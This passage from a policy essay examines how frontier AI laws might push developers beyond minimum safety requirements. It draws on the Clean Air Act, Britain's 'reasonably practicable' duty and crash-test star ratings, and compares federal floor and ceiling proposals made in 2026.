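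These tiers are based on money, though, which is only a rough guide to danger. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets officials raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending but not lower them. A company could therefore escape the law if better algorithms let it build an equally dangerous model with less computation. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have the regulator adjust the computation threshold as it becomes a worse guide to danger, and eventually define frontier models by what they can do.

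### Minimums that rise

A fixed minimum becomes less useful as models become more capable, so safety stagnates if companies do only what it requires. One remedy, which lawyers call technology-forcing, is to schedule increases to the minimum in the law, even if nobody yet knows how to meet them.

The best-known case is the American Clean Air Act of 1970. Congress ordered carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by 90 percent by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90 percent by 1976. No company could meet these limits at the time. The fine for selling a car that exceeded them was up to $10,000, more than most new cars cost.

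| Pollutant | Limit, in grams per mile | Original deadline (model year) | Limit took effect (model year) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994 |

The carmakers asked for more time. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused in 1972, but a federal court made it reconsider, and in 1973 it granted a one-year delay. Its interim limits were still strict enough that most 1975 models needed catalytic converters, which break down pollutants in the exhaust. Congress then postponed the full limits several times. The 90 percent cuts required by the law eventually came, but five or six years late for two pollutants and 18 years late for the third.

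The delays show the main weakness of this approach. Carmakers knew the government wouldn't shut down the American car industry, so they could reasonably bet on an extension. A government that sees AI as a race with China would have similar trouble enforcing a deadline that all the leading developers missed.

A schedule fixed in advance has an advantage over one that follows the industry's best practice, because a company that invents a safeguard doesn't raise its own target. An earlier case against the carmakers suggests that this matters. In 1969 the Justice Department accused them of conspiring since 1953 to hold back pollution equipment, and they settled without admitting it.

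California had already found a way around such reluctance. Its law made exhaust controls compulsory once the state had approved two workable devices, whoever made them. In 1964 the state approved four, all from outside firms. The carmakers had said they couldn't be ready before the 1967 models, but they then fitted their own controls to the 1966 models. An AI law could likewise make a safeguard compulsory once academic researchers or independent testers had shown that it works. The leading developers would then gain less by keeping quiet about what is possible.

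Nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe the way regulators measure car emissions in grams per mile, so legislators would struggle to write a ten-year schedule. The current proposals schedule reviews instead. The FRONTIER Act would require officials to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them at least once a year. Under ARI's blueprint, a new version may relax a technical rule but never reduce the public's margin of safety. The blueprint also states that a developer that demonstrates stronger measures can prompt the regulator to require them next time. That guards against stagnation, but it brings back the ratchet effect, because a company that doesn't want stricter requirements has a reason not to demonstrate stronger measures.

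Legislators can also make a minimum change over time by tying it to outside practice, and the wording determines how demanding it is. In a 1978 decision about a nuclear reactor at Kalkar, Germany's Constitutional Court distinguished three phrases. "Generally recognized rules of technology" requires what most practitioners already accept. "State of the art" requires what the most advanced practice has achieved, even if most companies haven't caught up. "State of science and technology" requires whatever protection current science considers necessary, and if nobody can build it yet, the authorities must refuse permission.

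The FRONTIER Act's reference to "widely-accepted" practices is close to the weakest of these standards, which would let all firms comply even if none of them improved. The EU's AI Act is more demanding because it requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, but regulators or courts then have to keep working out what the state of the art is.

### Open-ended duties

Britain's main workplace safety law sets no fixed level of safety at which an employer can be sure it has done enough. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Act followed a 1972 inquiry led by Lord Robens, which concluded that Britain had too much safety law and that this led people to think of safety as detailed rules imposed from outside. The inquiry into Three Mile Island reached a similar conclusion in 1979.

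The test comes from a 1949 case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, about a collapse on an underground road that killed a miner. The court weighed the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avoid it. An employer can leave out a precaution only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and in a prosecution the employer must prove it could not reasonably have done more.

Suppose a factory has a 1 percent chance each year of an explosion that would kill 10 people. A new valve would halve that chance for 20 years, saving one life on average (10 × 0.005 × 20 = 1). If a life counts as £2 million, an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject a valve that costs £3 million. Under the British duty, the factory probably has to install it, since £3 million is more than £2 million but not grossly more. The factory has to apply the same test to the next precaution, and again whenever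 a precaution gets cheaper.

A company can't satisfy such a duty just by completing a list or by being more careful than careless rivals. The evidence that the duty works is encouraging but weak. Deaths of employees at work in Britain fell from 651 in 1974 to well under 150 a year recently, but the country also closed most of its mines and heavy industry over that period.

The duty's main drawback is uncertainty. Ragnar Löfstedt's 2011 review for the British government found wide support for the duty but also confusion about it, especially among small businesses that couldn't tell when they had done enough. Some of them presumably waste money on trivial risks. This objection applies less to frontier developers, which have large legal departments.

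Organizations can still treat an open-ended duty as paperwork. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The air force had a "safety case" for the plane, a documented argument that its risks were as low as reasonably practicable. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people responsible had treated the safety case as a formality because they assumed the Nimrod was safe after 30 years of flying.

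The FRONTIER Act includes a test that resembles the British duty but requires less. The verifiers of the largest developers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has $100 billion in expected benefits and $40 billion in expected harm, and a $1 billion safeguard would halve the harm. The model would pass the bill's test without the safeguard, but the British duty would require it. The bill's test would also require less as models become more useful. Congress could fix this by having verifiers judge whether each additional safeguard is worth its cost.

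### Grades above the pass mark

When a law only separates companies that comply from those that don't, customers can't tell an excellent company from an adequate one. Grades above the minimum restore the reward for exceeding it, as car safety shows.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began publishing crash-test results in the late 1970s. The legally required test crashed cars into a barrier at 30 miles per hour. The agency ran its own test at 35, with about 36 percent more energy, and did not require carmakers to pass it. It introduced star ratings for 1994 models. Five stars in the frontal test meant someone in the car had at most a 10 percent chance of serious injury, and one star meant at least 46 percent.

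The scores reflected real differences in safety. Charles Kahane, an NHTSA statistician, found in 1994 that in head-on collisions between two cars, a belted driver in a car with a good score was 20 to 25 percent less likely to die than one in a car with a poor score. In Europe, carmakers responded to a similar program in 1997 by insisting that no car could earn four stars for protecting its occupants. Volvo's S40 earned four within months, and in 2001 a car earned five for the first time. No law had changed, so the scores probably caused much of this improvement.

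Grades become less effective over time, however. By the mid-2000s almost every new car earned four or five stars in the American frontal test, so carmakers gained little by improving further, and the agency introduced harder tests for 2011 models. Carmakers also reinforced the side of the car that a test struck and neglected the other. A grading program therefore has to keep changing its tests, and it costs more to run than a pass mark.

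Illinois could give developers more reason to exceed the minimum by asking auditors to grade them. At present a thin framework and a thorough one can both pass. Grading would require common measures of safety, which researchers haven't agreed on yet, and a bad measure would reward the wrong work. Insurers, investors and government buyers might care about the grades even if few private customers did.

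### Liability after compliance

If a law keeps negligence suits available, a firm that meets every duty the law lists can still be found negligent. In the worked example on safe harbors, spending fell all the way to the minimum only when immunity was nearly certain, and evidence from medicine suggests a smaller effect.

A legislature can decide whether firms that meet a regulator's minimum can still be sued. American law treats drugs and medical devices differently in this respect, although the Food and Drug Administration regulates both. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court allowed a suit by a musician who had lost an arm after an injection of a drug whose warning label the agency had approved. A year earlier, in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the Court had blocked a suit over a heart catheter the agency had also approved, because Congress had barred states from adding requirements for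 such devices. Drug makers therefore still have a legal reason to improve their warnings after approval, while makers of approved devices have much less reason to exceed the agency's requirements.

Under open liability, juries can punish a company for a sensible decision that turned out badly. Open liability also can't do much about disasters that would cost more than the company owns. ARI accepts these drawbacks. Under its blueprint, passing an examination gives a developer neither immunity nor a presumption in its favor.

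The FRONTIER Act would probably leave developers open to negligence suits, but it would protect their verifiers. Someone hurt in a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and not even for that if the verifier had followed the regulations. A verifier's main worry would be losing its license, which could happen if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe. Some protection may be necessary to attract verifiers, since a single catastrophe could bankrupt a small auditing firm. But developers choose and pay their verifiers, so a verifier with little to fear from lawsuits has less reason to risk annoying a client. ARI would relax auditors' liability only while the government is examining the same risks itself.

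### Rewards for going further

Regulators can also directly reward firms for exceeding a minimum. The largest American attempt was the EPA's National Environmental Performance Track, which ran from 2000 to 2009. A factory could join if it had a good compliance record, a system for managing its environmental effects, and specific goals that went beyond the law. In return it got public recognition, a low priority for routine inspections, and somewhat less paperwork. For example, members could store hazardous waste for 180 days instead of the usual 90.

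The program attracted only about 550 members by the end. In 2007 the EPA's inspector general checked a sample of 30 members and found that only two had met all their goals, though most had made progress on some. Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash concluded in a 2014 study that members stood out less for their environmental results than for their eagerness to engage with government and the public. The EPA had offered modest rewards for goals that factories chose themselves, and it lacked a reliable way to tell whether members performed better than similar factories outside the program.

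A similar program for AI would probably attract the developers best at public relations. Rewarding participants with lighter inspection would be especially risky, because a developer with a good reputation may also have the most capable models, and inspectors who visit less often will learn of problems later.

Government purchasing looks more promising. OpenAI's federal proposal includes a "procurement gate", according to a review by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. A gate that only requires companies to meet certain conditions is another minimum, since every company that meets them is equally eligible. If agencies instead scored bidders on safety and gave the score substantial weight, a developer would gain from each improvement that put it ahead of a rival. Taxpayers would sometimes pay more for a less capable model, and agencies would need the same trustworthy measures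 that a star rating does.

### Federal floors and federal ceilings

A state or Congress can make all of these choices, but a federal law also has to settle what the states may still do. Buzbee (2007) argues that federal floors and ceilings are not mirror images. If Congress sets a floor too low, a state can correct the mistake for its own residents. Under a ceiling, only the federal government can correct that mistake. Buzbee prefers to call a ceiling a "unitary federal choice", because it replaces many decision-makers with one.

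Companies could still exceed the federal minimum, but a ceiling that bars stricter state rules removes one of their reasons to act early. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $10 million to build now and $20 million to build in a rush after a new law. If three states each have an independent 25 percent chance of requiring it, the chance that at least one will is 58 percent. Waiting then costs $11.6 million on average, so the developer builds it now. If only Congress can require it, and the chance of that is 10 percent, waiting costs $2 million on average.

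However, a ceiling could encourage some experiments by weakening the ratchet effect. A developer that fears its new test will become compulsory has less to fear when only one legislature can require it than when 50 can. For expensive safeguards that rivals could easily copy, this may even be the stronger effect.

States also try out rules that Congress later adopts. CSIS describes how California legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it, and how New York dropped a similar one from the RAISE Act. Illinois then enacted a yearly audit requirement, and the FRONTIER Act now proposes one nationwide. If Congress had imposed a ceiling in 2025, Illinois couldn't have enacted its requirement, and the federal bill might not contain one either.

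### The case for one national rule

Supporters of a ceiling have better arguments than the convenience of AI companies. President Trump declared in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state regimes (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues from experience with other digital technologies that a patchwork of state rules is costly, confusing and self-defeating. The time staff spend reconciling one state's 15-day reporting deadline with another's 72-hour deadline doesn't make any model safer. So far, though, the three state laws are so similar that this burden is small, and a developer can handle most of it by following the strictest one.

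A stronger argument for a federal minimum is that the federal government is better equipped than the states to set one. Bullock (2026) points out in *Congress Should Do Something* that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare framework in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. Illinois requires competent auditors but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them, so Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. The Commerce Department has decades of experience writing technical regulations, and states lack comparable access to national security expertise. A federal minimum could therefore be higher in practice than anything the states can enforce.

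That is an argument for a strong federal law, which doesn't need to include a ceiling on state rules. Passing the law may require one, though, because some Republicans will support new duties only in exchange for preemption. Bullock was writing about the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft that would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating" AI development for three years. He judged its preemption too broad but would accept a one-to-one trade, in which federal rules on audits, transparency and incident reports replace only state rules on the same subjects.

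His trade also depends on the federal agency doing its job. If the Commerce Department were weak, the states' minimums would still apply under a federal floor, but under a federal ceiling developers would face little more than the statute and whatever lawsuits survive.

### The federal proposals in 2026

The draft's sponsors, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, moved toward such a trade when they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project had criticized the June draft, saying it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The FRONTIER Act still sets a federal ceiling, though a narrower one than the draft did.

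| Proposal | Federal minimum | What states could add | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Frameworks that meet federal requirements, audits, outside verification of the largest developers | Nothing on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports; rules for deployers, minors and state purchasing survive | Bill in the House, not enacted |
| Senator Cantwell's framework | Federal standards, with an independent audit before release | None of its six principles mentions state law | Principles for future legislation |
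| ARI's blueprint | Federal standards, with government examiners | Anything stricter than the federal rule | Advocacy group's proposal |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The state laws' main duties, plus a federal evaluation that can't block a release | Little, since it would preempt the states | Company's proposal |
| Anthropic's framework | Federal testing, with power to block or reverse a release | Depends on the bill that implements it | Company's proposal; the company has also circulated a draft bill |

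ARI's plan is the only one of the five that is clearly a floor. Under its "compliance equivalence" provision, a developer that obeys the federal rule also satisfies a state rule if the federal one covers the same conduct and protects people at least as well. If Illinois required a yearly audit and the federal government required a better one, the developer would need only the federal audit. If California then required two audits, the developer would have to do both. This removes duplicate paperwork and keeps the threat of stricter state law, but companies would still have to keep track of 50 legislatures, and courts would have to decide which of two rules is more protective. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which would force a review but might leave nothing in its place.

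OpenAI's blueprint, published on June 2, would copy the state laws into federal law and then preempt the states. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that Congress can cancel state laws in a day, but the evaluation methods and qualified assessors that the federal system depends on don't exist yet. The FRONTIER Act has a similar problem, because it gives large developers a year after enactment to publish a conforming framework. Congress could avoid a gap by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement is working.

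According to the same review, the federal evaluators proposed in OpenAI's blueprint would have a deadline, after which a developer could release its model even if they had not finished. But the blueprint rejects a blanket safe harbor from liability for severe harms, whereas OpenAI had supported a liability shield in Illinois that spring. A ceiling does less damage if injured people can still sue, though the blueprint states its rejection of a safe harbor only as a principle.

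Anthropic followed eight days later with a plan modeled on aircraft regulation. A government power to block or withdraw a model gives developers a reason to keep a margin of safety, much like California's power over Waymo's permits. The September Senate draft that Stan described includes a similar power. If Congress kept the draft's duty of care open-ended, such a law could give developers more reason to exceed the minimum than today's state laws do, even though it would be a ceiling.

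Cantwell's framework, announced on October 7, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write measurable standards and update them regularly, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). No covered model could go on sale until an independent audit confirmed that it met them. This minimum would be higher and more definite than any state has enacted, but being more definite, it would also show developers more clearly where they could stop. Whether they would do more than the minimum would depend on the bill that followed.

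Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December. The FRONTIER Act has three sponsors from each party, but LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a legislative record from September, shows no action after the House sent the bill to two committees on July 23. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, so her principles will carry more weight once her party takes control of the Senate.
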